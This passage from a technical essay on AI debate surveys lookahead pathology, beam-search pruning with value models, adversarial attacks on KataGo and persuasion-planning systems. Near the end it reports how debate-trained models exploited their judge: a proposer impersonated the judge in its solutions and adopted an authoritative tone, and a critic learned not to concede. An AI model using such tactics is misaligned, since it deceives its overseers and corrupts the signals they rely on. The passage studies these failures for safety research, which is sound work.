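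Searching all the way to the verdict is also expensive. With one rebuttal, the tree required about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost around $500 per question. If the critic could answer each rebuttal in 20 ways, the tree would have a million endings for the judge to score and would cost about 20 times as much.

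## Looking ahead with an inexact forecast of the verdict

A debater that can't search all the way to the verdict can stop a few statements ahead and use a value model to forecast how each unfinished debate will end. It then runs minimax search on the forecasts as if they were verdicts. In some games, looking further ahead makes decisions worse, even though the forecasts then come from nearer the end. This happens because taking maxima and minima of inexact forecasts can magnify their errors. Researchers call this effect minimax pathology or lookahead pathology.

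Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently discovered game-tree pathology around 1980, when people were trying to explain mathematically why searching deeper makes chess programs play better. Judea Pearl analyzed it soon afterwards, and had already invented the game that became its standard example.

### Splitting a board

Pearl's game starts with a square board with a random 1 or 0 on every square. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The other player cuts what remains in half horizontally and discards one half. They take turns until a single square is left. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. Otherwise, the other player wins.

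On a large board, the player who moves last can nearly always force a win if each square has more than a 38.2% chance of holding a 1, and nearly always loses if the chance is lower. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) therefore set the chance at exactly 38.2%, which gives both sides a reasonable chance of winning.

The obvious way to rate an unfinished game is to count the remaining 1s. This count is a sensible guide to who can force a win, and it becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. Even so, Nau calculated that deeper search often led to worse choices. Looking further ahead tended to help when up to seven moves were left. As games got longer than that, extra depth more often lowered the chance of picking the winning move, unless the search came within a move or so of the end.

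### How a small error grows

The effect is easiest to derive for a game with two moves at every position, no draws, and outcomes that are independent of one another. A position is won for the player about to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the share of lost positions, L, is the same at every level, then

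L = (1 − L)²,

which gives L = 0.382. The other 0.618 of positions are won.

Suppose a value model misclassifies a lost position as won with a small probability e_L and a won position as lost with a small probability e_W, and that these errors are independent. We then look one move ahead from some position and work out its value from the model's forecasts.

If the position is lost, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Misreading either one makes our position look won, so the chance of an error is about 2 · e_W.

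If the position is really won, at least one of the two moves leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If both do, an error requires the model to misread both, which is rare enough to ignore. If only one does, misreading that one is enough to hide the winning move. Exactly one move leads to a lost position in 2 × 0.382 × 0.618 = 0.472 of all positions, or 0.472 / 0.618 = 0.764 of won positions. The chance of an error is therefore about 0.764 · e_L.

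Looking two moves ahead applies both steps. A lost position then looks won with probability

2 × 0.764 · e_L = 1.53 · e_L,

and the error for won positions grows by the same factor. If the model misreads 1% of positions of either kind, a search two levels deep misreads 1.5% of lost positions. At four levels it misreads 2.3%, and at ten levels 7.2%.

The error grows only in lost positions. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, compare the cases for a single step. If the model misjudges 10% of positions, looking one move ahead gives the wrong result for 19% of lost positions, but only 9% of positions with one winning move and 1% of those with two. They conclude that any game that both players could win should have some parts where lookahead hurts. A debater in a lost position who searches harder therefore tends to find a move that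 the model wrongly rates as winning.

With more moves to choose from, the errors grow faster. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, reproduces an edited version of the 1980 analysis, where the average growth per level for b moves works out to

b · L/(1 − L), with L = (1 − L)^b.

This is 1.24 for two moves (the square root of 1.53), 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty. The formula assumes that errors are rare compared with 1/b, so it describes only the start of the growth.

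Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), a companion result, shows that for an infinite class of regular game trees and almost any evaluation with independent errors, the chance of a correct choice approaches that of a random move as the search gets deeper. Every available move becomes more and more likely to receive the same backed-up value, so the player has to choose among them at random.

### How fast forecasts must improve

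The derivation assumes that forecasts are equally accurate at every depth. If they are better near the end, the improvement can outweigh the growth in error. With two moves per position, the error rate has to fall by a factor of 1.53 every two levels to break even, a cut of about 35%, or 19% per level. With forty moves, it would have to fall by 87% every two levels.

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, reports Pearl's stricter condition that the error must fall by more than 50% at each successive depth. This doesn't match the derivation for two moves. The two would agree if Pearl's figure referred to accuracy, defined as 1 divided by the error rate, over a full round of two moves, because that has to rise by 53%. Either way, forecasts that improve only slightly with depth aren't good enough when outcomes are independent. This is how Pearl's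 game can be pathological even though counting 1s works better on small boards.

### Why chess programs escape

In chess and checkers, deeper search has almost always produced stronger programs. One explanation is that outcomes in those games aren't independent. A player who is a rook ahead will usually still be a rook ahead after most of the available moves.

To test this, Nau compared Pearl's game with a second game that has the same board and moves but a different rule for filling the squares. Every move in the game tree gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a square holds a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Squares that share most of their moves therefore tend to have the same value. Nau simulated 3,200 games of each kind with seven moves left and measured how often the search chose a winning move over a losing one, which guessing would do 50% of the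 time.

| Moves per position | Independent squares, 1 level of search | Independent squares, 5 levels | Related squares, 1 level | Related squares, 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% | 92.4% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 62.4% | 93.6% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 56.9% | 94.8% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 96.9% | 99.8% |

With independent squares, deeper search helps when there are two moves and hurts when there are three or more. With related squares it always helps.

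Beal's later analysis shows why. Errors grow because many won positions have only one winning move, and these positions are rarer when neighbouring positions tend to have the same value. Suppose that in a share c of cases, all the positions one move away are alike. For two moves, Beal's formula for the growth over two levels then becomes

4 · L · (1 − c),

where L rises slightly with c. With c = 0 this is the familiar 1.53. It drops below 1 when c reaches about 0.42, and at c = 0.7 it is 0.56, so lookahead removes almost half of the errors every two levels. In the chess endgame of king and pawn against king, Beal measured values of c between 0.7 and 0.8.

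This may not be the whole explanation. In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko added noise to evaluations of another chess endgame, king and rook against king. They found that similarity between neighbouring positions was not enough to account for the success of minimax, and that minimax on noisy scores shifts the backed-up values in a consistent direction. As Zuckerman and colleagues explain, a shift that affects all the moves about equally doesn't change their order, so the values can become less accurate while the choices improve. A debater could likewise be far too confident after a deep search and still have found its best statement.

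### Early endings and finer scores

Pearl's own explanation was that real games have many early endings. A checkmate ten moves into a game has an exact value, and a deeper search finds more such positions. Every game on Pearl's board lasts equally long, so a deeper search finds no early endings.

Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this in an experiment from the 1980s. Some unfinished boards already have a certain winner. If one row consists entirely of 1s, for example, the player who cuts horizontally can keep that row until the end. Abramson compared the usual count of 1s with a version that also detected a few such patterns. For each board size, one player looked only at the next moves while the other looked further ahead, and they played 100 random games at each search depth. The improved version removed the pathology wherever it occurred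 with the plain count. It also helped where there was no pathology. In one 12-move game, a player searching ten moves ahead at the start won 66 of 100 games with the plain count and 90 with the improved version. Avoiding pathology therefore doesn't require the game to end early, as long as the evaluation detects when the outcome is settled.

Another reason is that most positions in real games have finer values than won or lost. *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) used a model with finely graded, independent values, and it wasn't pathological. If a game starts balanced, positions a few moves later are still close to balanced, so a small error can easily make a win look like a loss. Positions further ahead are more often clearly won or clearly lost, and the same error does no harm. Evaluations therefore become more reliable with depth even if the typical size of their errors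 doesn't change.

The benefit disappears if the scale is too coarse. Taking maxima discards low scores and taking minima discards high ones. Luštrek's 2007 thesis on pathology in search, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, explains that this soon shrinks a short scale to two values, after which it behaves like a game of wins and losses. In *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007) simulated 10,000 trees per setting to find how many distinct scores would make a five-level search as reliable as a one-level search. When outcomes were independent, the five-level search needed 11 scores with two moves per position, 30 with six and 85 with nine.

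Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, examined these factors together. In simulated games, pathology was more common and more severe with more moves per position, fewer distinct scores and less similarity between nearby positions. They also found pathology in real games. According to Zuckerman and colleagues' summary, lookahead helped overall in the chess endgames but hurt in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. It hurt in 19.7% of positions in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. A modified version of the African board game kalah was pathological throughout when players had enough moves to choose from. In ordinary chess, though, the effect is minor and limited to some positions.

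### When tree search averages

Monte Carlo tree search averages the results below each move instead of taking strict maxima and minima. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that this method can also make worse decisions when it searches more.

Nguyen and Ramanujan invented games in which they could control how easy it was to go wrong at each position. In the harshest version, a player who is winning always has exactly one move that keeps the win. Suppose every position offers two moves. Immediately after the winning player moves, 100% of the positions that follow the right move are won for that player, compared with 0% of those that follow the wrong move. One level further on, the shares are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The difference halves at every level, and five levels after the move it is only about 3 percentage points.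 A search that spreads its effort evenly over a deep tree is therefore comparing the averages of two nearly identical mixtures of won and lost positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that with enough exploration this search makes worse decisions as it grows, even if it knows the true value of every position it visits.

Their experiments used inexact forecasts, with 500 games per setting and between 10 and 100,000 search iterations. In the harshest games, more search led to worse decisions whatever the number of moves per position, the type of forecast or the amount of exploration. When 90% of the alternatives to the best move were losing, the problem appeared mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration. When half of them were losing, it almost vanished. Many of the forecasts imitated the finely graded scores of the chess program Stockfish, so a fine scale didn't prevent pathology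 in these games.

Nguyen and Ramanujan estimate that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled were at least as unforgiving as the 90% setting. But they demonstrated the pathology only in their artificial games and found few signs of it when they ran the same search on Pearl's game.

### A guarantee from poker

A well-known result seems to contradict all this. *DeepStack* (2017), by Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, describes a poker program that looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what comes after. At each decision it solves this shortened game approximately, which is known as depth-limited solving. If the network's errors never exceed ε, and the program runs T iterations of its solving algorithm at each decision, its exploitability is less than

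k₁ · ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Exploitability is how much an opponent who knew the program's strategy could gain against it on average. With plenty of iterations, the guaranteed limit grows only in proportion to the value error.

In minimax, if every forecast at the limit of the search is within ε of the value under best play, every maximum and minimum of those forecasts is also within ε of its correct value. The error at the top of the tree is therefore at most ε, however deep the search goes, and the chosen move is at most 2ε worse than the best one. A debater whose forecasts of the judge's probability were never off by more than 0.05 would lose at most 0.10 of that probability by choosing the wrong statement.

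The two results are compatible because the guarantee limits the size of the largest error, while the derivation of pathology concerns how often errors occur. In a game scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a misread position is off by 1. Even if the model misreads only 1% of positions, ε is 1, and a guarantee that the backed-up value is off by at most 1 is no help. The misreading rate can grow from 1% to 7% without violating the guarantee.

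With graded forecasts, deeper search can still do harm within the guarantee's limit. If the largest possible error is 0.05, the typical loss from a decision could rise from 0.01 to 0.04 as the search deepens. To rely on the guarantee, we would need to know the worst error among all the unfinished debates the search might reach. We can't infer that from a value model's average error on ordinary transcripts, and search may well reach unusual ones.

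### Whether debate resembles these games

The debate experiments so far don't show whether debaters have this problem. Irving and colleagues' pixel debates and Arcadia Alignment's small trees both ended in scores from the actual judge, so there were no forecast errors to amplify. The claims that follow are inferred from the games.

A debater can write a 100-word statement in more ways than anyone could list, but the effect of the search depends on how many statements it compares. If each side considered 16 statements at every turn and their outcomes were independent, then by Beal's formula a small misreading rate would grow by a factor of 5 every two levels.

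Verdicts also take few possible values. A single yes-or-no verdict has two, and the average of eight votes that Kenton and colleagues used has only nine. Kaluža and colleagues needed 11 even with just two moves per position, although their threshold depends on how they modeled the noise. A value model can forecast probabilities on a finer scale, but if the judge is usually certain, most forecasts will be close to 0 or 1.

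On the other hand, the continuations of a debate are closely related, and this kind of similarity protects chess programs. Sixteen replies from the same model to the same argument will probably rely on much of the same evidence, and many will amount to paraphrases.

The value model's errors are probably related too. Suppose it always gets neighbouring positions wrong together, because the same feature causes the error in each. In the two-move derivation, a lost position then looks won with probability e_W instead of 2 · e_W, because the second position adds no separate chance of error. A won position looks lost with probability e_L. Over two levels, the error rate is therefore multiplied by 1 instead of 1.53, so lookahead leaves it unchanged.

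Similarity is weakest when a question depends on one decisive statement. If a program has a single bug, one critique may present an input that breaks it while the other fifteen are about style. The critic then has only one winning move, and the value model will miss the win if it misreads that critique. Pathology therefore seems more likely in debates about code or proofs than in debates where many pieces of evidence each count for a little. Debates about code and proofs are also the easiest to end early, for instance by running the program on the critic's input. A concession or a verified quotation that settles the question could end other debates early, if the value model recognizes it.

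Most debates are also short. In a three-round debate, searching a few statements ahead may reach the end, where the judge's score replaces the forecast. In Nau's games with seven moves left, accuracy rose to 100% once the search came within one move of the end, even in the settings where it had been falling until then. A debater with limited compute might do better to consider a few candidate statements and search to the end than to consider many and stop halfway.

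The rating rule of Wang and colleagues is another safeguard because it discounts each reply. At 0.8 per reply, a rating two statements ahead has a weight of 0.64. This reduces the damage from deep errors, but also the influence of correct warnings from the same depth.

### Worse for the debater or worse for the truth

In all these games, a worse decision is one that makes the player less likely to win. A debater that makes worse decisions loses verdicts it could have won, which may make the judge's verdicts more or less accurate.

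In the games with independent squares and five moves per position, the chance of choosing the winning move fell from 59% to 54% as the search deepened. If Alice, who is defending the true answer, faces a choice like this between an opening that will convince the judge and one that won't, deeper search would lower her chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and the judge would be wrong more often. If Bob faces the same choice while defending a false answer, the judge would be right more often by the same amount. When both sides search with the same value model, the effect on accuracy depends on which of them more often has only one good move.

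Pathology is an unreliable protection against false arguments because it comes from forecast error, and a debater trying to win has every reason to train a better value model or search less deeply.

The two effects also require different tests. We can test whether lookahead hurts the debater by increasing its search depth against a fixed opponent and counting the verdicts it wins. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend similarly plotting decision quality against search effort before relying on tree search in a new setting. Testing whether lookahead makes true answers less likely to win requires questions with known answers, and we need to record results separately for debaters defending true and false answers.

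## Pruning unfinished arguments with a value model

A debater can also use a value model while it is still writing. It can compare sixteen first sentences, drop most of them and continue only the best, rather than finishing sixteen arguments and comparing those. This saves a lot of work. If an argument has ten sentences with four options for each, there are about a million possible arguments, but a debater that never keeps more than eight beginnings has to score fewer than 300 texts. Pruning this way is risky because dropping a beginning also drops every argument that could have started with it.

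### Expand, score, keep

In beam search with a beam width of 8, the debater keeps eight unfinished arguments at a time. At each step, it writes eight possible next sentences for each argument, scores all 64 extended versions with the value model and keeps the eight that score highest. When the arguments are complete, it uses the one with the highest score.

Nothing brings a discarded beginning back, whereas Monte Carlo tree search can return to a move it has neglected.

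### A sound line that looks weak early

Beam search can drop the best line of argument even when the value model makes no errors. Suppose Alice is arguing for Mercury and has two possible opening sentences. The first proposes averaging the distances over many years, which only works if a clear calculation follows. When Alice continues as she normally does, she finds that calculation 10% of the time and the judge ends at 0.95. Otherwise she gets lost in details and the judge ends at 0.30, so the average is 0.365. The second opening is a vague remark about Mercury's small orbit, after which the judge always ends at 0.50. An exact value model rates the vague remark higher, so with a beam width of 1, Alice drops the opening that could have led to the calculation.

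But the value model predicts what happens if Alice stops searching, and she was using it to decide where to search next. If she had kept the opening about averages and written eight continuations, she would have had a 57% chance of finding the calculation at least once, and the best continuation would have averaged 0.67.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs an extreme case. A response has H steps, and the value function is an exact average over the ways the model might continue. Beam search discards every response with the right first step by the halfway point, unless its width exceeds 2^(H/2 − 1). This threshold is 512 for twenty steps and about 524,000 for forty. An exact forecast of the best possible continuation would solve the problem even with a width of 1, but making that forecast would require a debater to already know its best continuation.

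### A flawed line that keeps passing

With an inexact value model, flawed lines can also outlast sound ones. Suppose 70% of the debater's beginnings are sound and survive each stage 80% of the time. Another 25% have ordinary flaws and survive each stage 40% of the time. The last 5% are flawed but contain something the value model overrates, like Bob's striking figure for Venus, and survive each stage 95% of the time.

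After five stages, a sound beginning is still in the beam with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and an overrated one with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. If every continuation stays in the same group as its beginning, the survivors divide as follows.

| Stages of pruning | Sound | Ordinary flaw | Overrated flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 85% | 1% | 14% |
| 10 | 71% | under 1% | 28% |
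| 20 | 31% | under 1% | 69% |

Pruning helps at first because it removes the ordinary flaws. Once they are gone, each further stage mostly replaces sound beginnings with overrated ones.

This depends on the error lasting from stage to stage. Bob's figure stays in the text, so it raises the score at every stage. If the value model's errors were instead independent at each stage, a flawed beginning would need an error in its favor each time, and few would survive ten stages.

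### Verifiers that misrank solutions

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Two open models with 7 billion parameters each, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, wrote the solutions. A verifier served as the value model and scored the unfinished solutions. They tested two verifiers, an outcome value model that predicted the chance of reaching the right final answer and a process reward model that predicted whether the latest step was correct.

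The baseline was repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions independently, without pruning. Both methods produced between 1 and 32 finished solutions, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct. Beam search wrote eight continuations for each partial solution it kept, so it used far more computation for the same number of finished solutions.

With one finished solution, beam search was clearly better than repeated sampling. On GSM8K, beam search guided by the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by the time each method had produced 16 solutions, and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook beam search guided by the outcome model at only 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

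The table gives beam search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath. For the last row, the solver and verifiers were trained without any problems from level 5, the hardest.

| Problems | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
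| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search fell furthest behind on hard problems, where it is supposed to be most useful because a random attempt rarely succeeds. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since both methods probably solve most of the easy problems and so can't differ much there.

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined searches that had failed with the outcome model at a width of 8. They called a beginning valid if at least one of several attempts to finish it reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had generated valid beginnings and then discarded all of them. In the rest, it had generated no valid beginnings at some step. The verifier's mistakes were most common where valid beginnings were rare.

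Increasing the number of candidate first steps up to 256 didn't solve this. More problems had at least one valid first step available, but the verifier's success at keeping one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell.

In one test, the search randomly selected eight beginnings to keep, with odds that depended on their scores. At the most random setting, if scores run from 0 to 1, the highest possible score gave a beginning only about 10% better odds than the lowest. This setting still kept a valid beginning more often than taking the top eight did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 on unfamiliar level 5 problems. The top eight may often have been near copies that shared the same mistake, whereas a random eight would be more varied.

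These results measure whether at least one of many solutions is correct, which suits mathematics when something else can check the answers. A debater has to choose one argument, so its situation is closer to the cases with one finished solution, where beam search performed best.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, measured the accuracy of beam search at widths of 1 to 4, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At width k, the search generated k continuations for each of k partial solutions. When a process reward model scored the candidates, increasing the width from 1 to 4 raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. When the score was instead perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it, the same increase in width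 barely changed Qwen's accuracy and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9.

Dalal and colleagues explain the difference by the scorer's noise. If a correct step is better than an incorrect one by Δ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, they estimate that the largest useful number of candidates is

1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

This is about 2.6 when Δ = σ, 8 when Δ = 2σ and 91 when Δ = 3σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger search.

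However, the formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, no matter how many the search generates, so every extra candidate is wrong. If the share of correct steps stayed constant instead, equal noise on every candidate would not make a larger pool worse, just as it doesn't in best-of-N. The losses under perplexity may not be real, since Llama's accuracy at width 4 had a standard error of 3.4 points, but if they are, perplexity must have favoured worse steps.

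The verifiers in these experiments are trained to score reasoning rather than persuasion, using labels for whether a solution reached the right answer or whether a step was sound. A debater's value model instead predicts a verdict, which may favour a falsehood. The mathematical results still suggest that a debater using a poor value model will often prune its own winning arguments, whether they are true or false.

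### What more search corrects in Go

A debater's opponent has a reason to steer the debate towards whatever the value model misjudges, whereas in mathematics nobody is trying to make the verifier fail. The best evidence on this comes from KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that suggests moves and predicts the winner. Its search budget is the number of times it visits positions in the search tree before each move, and it is superhuman from about 128 visits.

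*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These adversaries could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. They lose to human amateurs.

One adversary got KataGo to pass while behind on points, which ended the game. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Even when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won only 88% of games when KataGo used 8 visits and 8% when KataGo used 16. At 32 visits the attack no longer worked, so a few moves of lookahead were enough to correct this error.

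The other adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, then attacked the result. Every attack in the table except the passing trick is a form of the cyclic attack.

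| KataGo version and attack | Adversary's win rate, smaller search budget | Adversary's win rate, larger search budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, passing trick | 88% at 8 visits | 8% at 16 visits |
| 2022, original cyclic attack | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, attack A | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
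| After nine rounds, attack B | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |

The last two rows report results against the same network. More search almost eliminated one of its weaknesses but left most of the other, so even if search removes one of a value model's errors, it may not remove the others. Tseng and colleagues also found that KataGo needed a larger increase in search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself with a fixed search budget.

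Wang, Gleave and colleagues examined what search corrects in ten positions where KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost using a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

An adversary can also adapt to deeper search. After training against KataGo with at most 256 visits, the adversary made its capture an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. After training against up to 131,072 visits, it could beat KataGo with 10 million visits, and in those games the average delay was 8.4 moves. A debate opponent could similarly learn to make a misleading case that benefits it only just beyond the debater's lookahead.

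KataGo is still in a better position than a debater, because all of its errors are forecast errors, which enough search would eventually remove. A debater also faces verdict errors, which would remain however far it searched.

### Planning for persuasion

TreeDebater, the competitive debating system from Wang, Ye and colleagues, plans its debates using a learned forecast of persuasiveness. Before a debate, it proposes several main claims and builds a tree of likely counterarguments, answers to them and so on under each. One small Llama model rates how strongly an argument attacks the one above it, and another rates how strongly it supports the argument two levels up, which is on the same side. The average of these two scores is the starting rating for arguments deep in the tree, and the minimax search looks only as far ahead as the remaining speeches allow. The language model that writes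 the speech uses the ratings to decide what to argue. TreeDebater doesn't prune the trees as it builds them.

The rating models were trained on data from Kialo, a debating website where people had judged the impact of arguments. They sorted arguments into three levels of impact correctly 67% of the time for supporting arguments and 72% for attacking ones. The system therefore plans using rough predictions of what readers find effective.

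In the evaluation, people listened to debates between TreeDebater and an earlier system, Agent4Debate, on motions such as whether labor unions benefit economic growth. When both systems wrote a speech for the same point in a debate, listeners preferred TreeDebater's in 45% of comparisons and Agent4Debate's in 28%, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the underlying model. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 50% and 20%. In full debates using Gemini, 46% of votes moved towards TreeDebater and 13% towards Agent4Debate. With DeepSeek, the figures were 40% and 30%.

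These full debates covered only four motions with Gemini and seven with DeepSeek. TreeDebater also revised its speeches using feedback from a simulated audience, so the trees may not be the only reason for its results. The motions had no correct answers, so the evaluation measured persuasiveness and did not test whether the search favoured truth.

Other systems search over conversations with a simulated listener. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) applies Monte Carlo tree search to Persuasion for Good, a collection of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. To increase user engagement, the search tries three options per move, looks up to 15 moves deep and uses about 700 invented listener profiles.

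*A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the type of move a persuader should make next, such as an emotional appeal. In each simulation, one language model plays both the persuader and the listener until the conversation ends. A success earns 1 point, minus 0.001 for each turn. After each simulation, the search raises the probability of the moves in the highest-scoring conversation so far. Successful conversations differ in score only by their length, so the search ends up imitating the one in which the simulated listener gave in soonest. That listener may simply have been unusually easy to persuade.

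The method outperformed earlier ones on four dialogue tasks, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters did better than ChatGPT when using it. For the charity conversations, ChatGPT compared replies at 154 points in 20 dialogues and chose the more persuasive one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues noticed bias in such automated judgments, so they also asked people to compare versions of the system with different levels of search. These people rated motivation, persuasion, emotion and overall quality, but not whether the persuader's claims about the charity were true.

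## Which judge errors optimized debaters exploit

Suppose the judge gives one of Bob's arguments 20 points more than it deserves. The error may be random, with a cause peculiar to that argument, such as a misread phrase, so it won't help Bob in his next debate. Or it may be systematic and recur whenever an argument has some feature. If the judge overrates every argument that contains a precise figure, Bob can use precise figures in later debates too.

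### Recurring errors are easier to find

Suppose a tenth of Bob's drafts contain a precise figure and get 20 undeserved points for it. Every draft also gets a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. The random errors have a larger average square than the systematic errors, 64 compared with 40, but only 0.6% of drafts gain 20 points or more from random error. If Bob writes 16 drafts, he has an 81% chance of at least one with a precise figure and only a 9.5% chance of at least one with a random gain that large. With 100 drafts, about ten would contain a figure, and he could pick the one with the most favorable random error and benefit from both errors.

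Averaging several votes from the judge reduces random error but not systematic error, and a panel of different models may not help much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model panel was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

### Search starts afresh on every question

Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a trick that always wins. With 16 drafts per question, Bob finds it on 1.6% of questions, and that rate is the same after a hundred debates.

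Training changes the model's weights, so a success on one question affects what the model writes on the next. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds that the debater uses a trick by

exp(η · Δ),

where Δ is the extra reward that the trick earns and η is the size of a training step. If η · Δ is 0.1, a trick that starts at one in a thousand reaches even odds after 69 rounds and 99% after 115. Random errors can't drive this growth. A wording that benefits from one on this question gains nothing on the next, so its Δ averages zero.

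Training can also reach arguments that the original model would almost never write, if a series of small changes leads to them and each change raises the reward. This is one reason a trained critic might behave differently from the best-of-10 critics that Arcadia Alignment tested. But search can exploit a judge error that occurs only on the current question, which training would average away.

### A lone proposer learns to impersonate the judge

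Kenton and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more frequent. They used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, and hid the right answers from the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model initially solved slightly fewer, but soon overtook the judge.

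In the baseline, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge voted on it without hearing a critic. On problems the proposer had not trained on, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The judge's accuracy would be misleading here, because a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time if 70% of the solutions are right.

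The proposer had learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in comments within its solutions. These comments appeared in around 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all solutions by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

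Impersonation doesn't depend on the content of a problem, so a model that learns it on some problems can use it on others. Another result fits this explanation. A proposer that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for true answers got much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. The difference was far smaller when the reward came from the judge, as we would expect if models had partly learned ways to get high scores from the judge that work just as well on new problems. But the difference was also small for debaters that exploited the judge much less, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why.

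### What a trained critic changed

In the debate version, the same model also played the critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the lone proposer and 74.7% for the debating proposer. A proposer trained on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the lone proposer's accuracy.

That gain is small. It matters more that the debating proposer stayed near its peak accuracy as training continued, while the lone proposer got worse. On tasks without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training the lone proposer.

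However, the debating proposer also learned more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and they used only half of each batch to train the solutions. Slower learning could therefore explain some of the delay in judge exploitation, though it less obviously explains the higher peak. When they matched players against slightly earlier and later versions of their opponents, the proposer seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic at about 25%.

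The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which rarely won a majority of the votes. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In their post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues call many of the critic's attempts at persuasion, such as writing in capital letters, silly and superficial.

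Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something in training restricts them. They suggest more generally that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. This is a hypothesis, but the lone proposer did learn to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried.

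A frozen critic didn't provide the same protection. In preliminary experiments, proposers trained against one did no better than the lone proposer, and some did worse. This suggests that the critic has to keep adapting to what the proposer learns.

### A judge that can't check the mathematics

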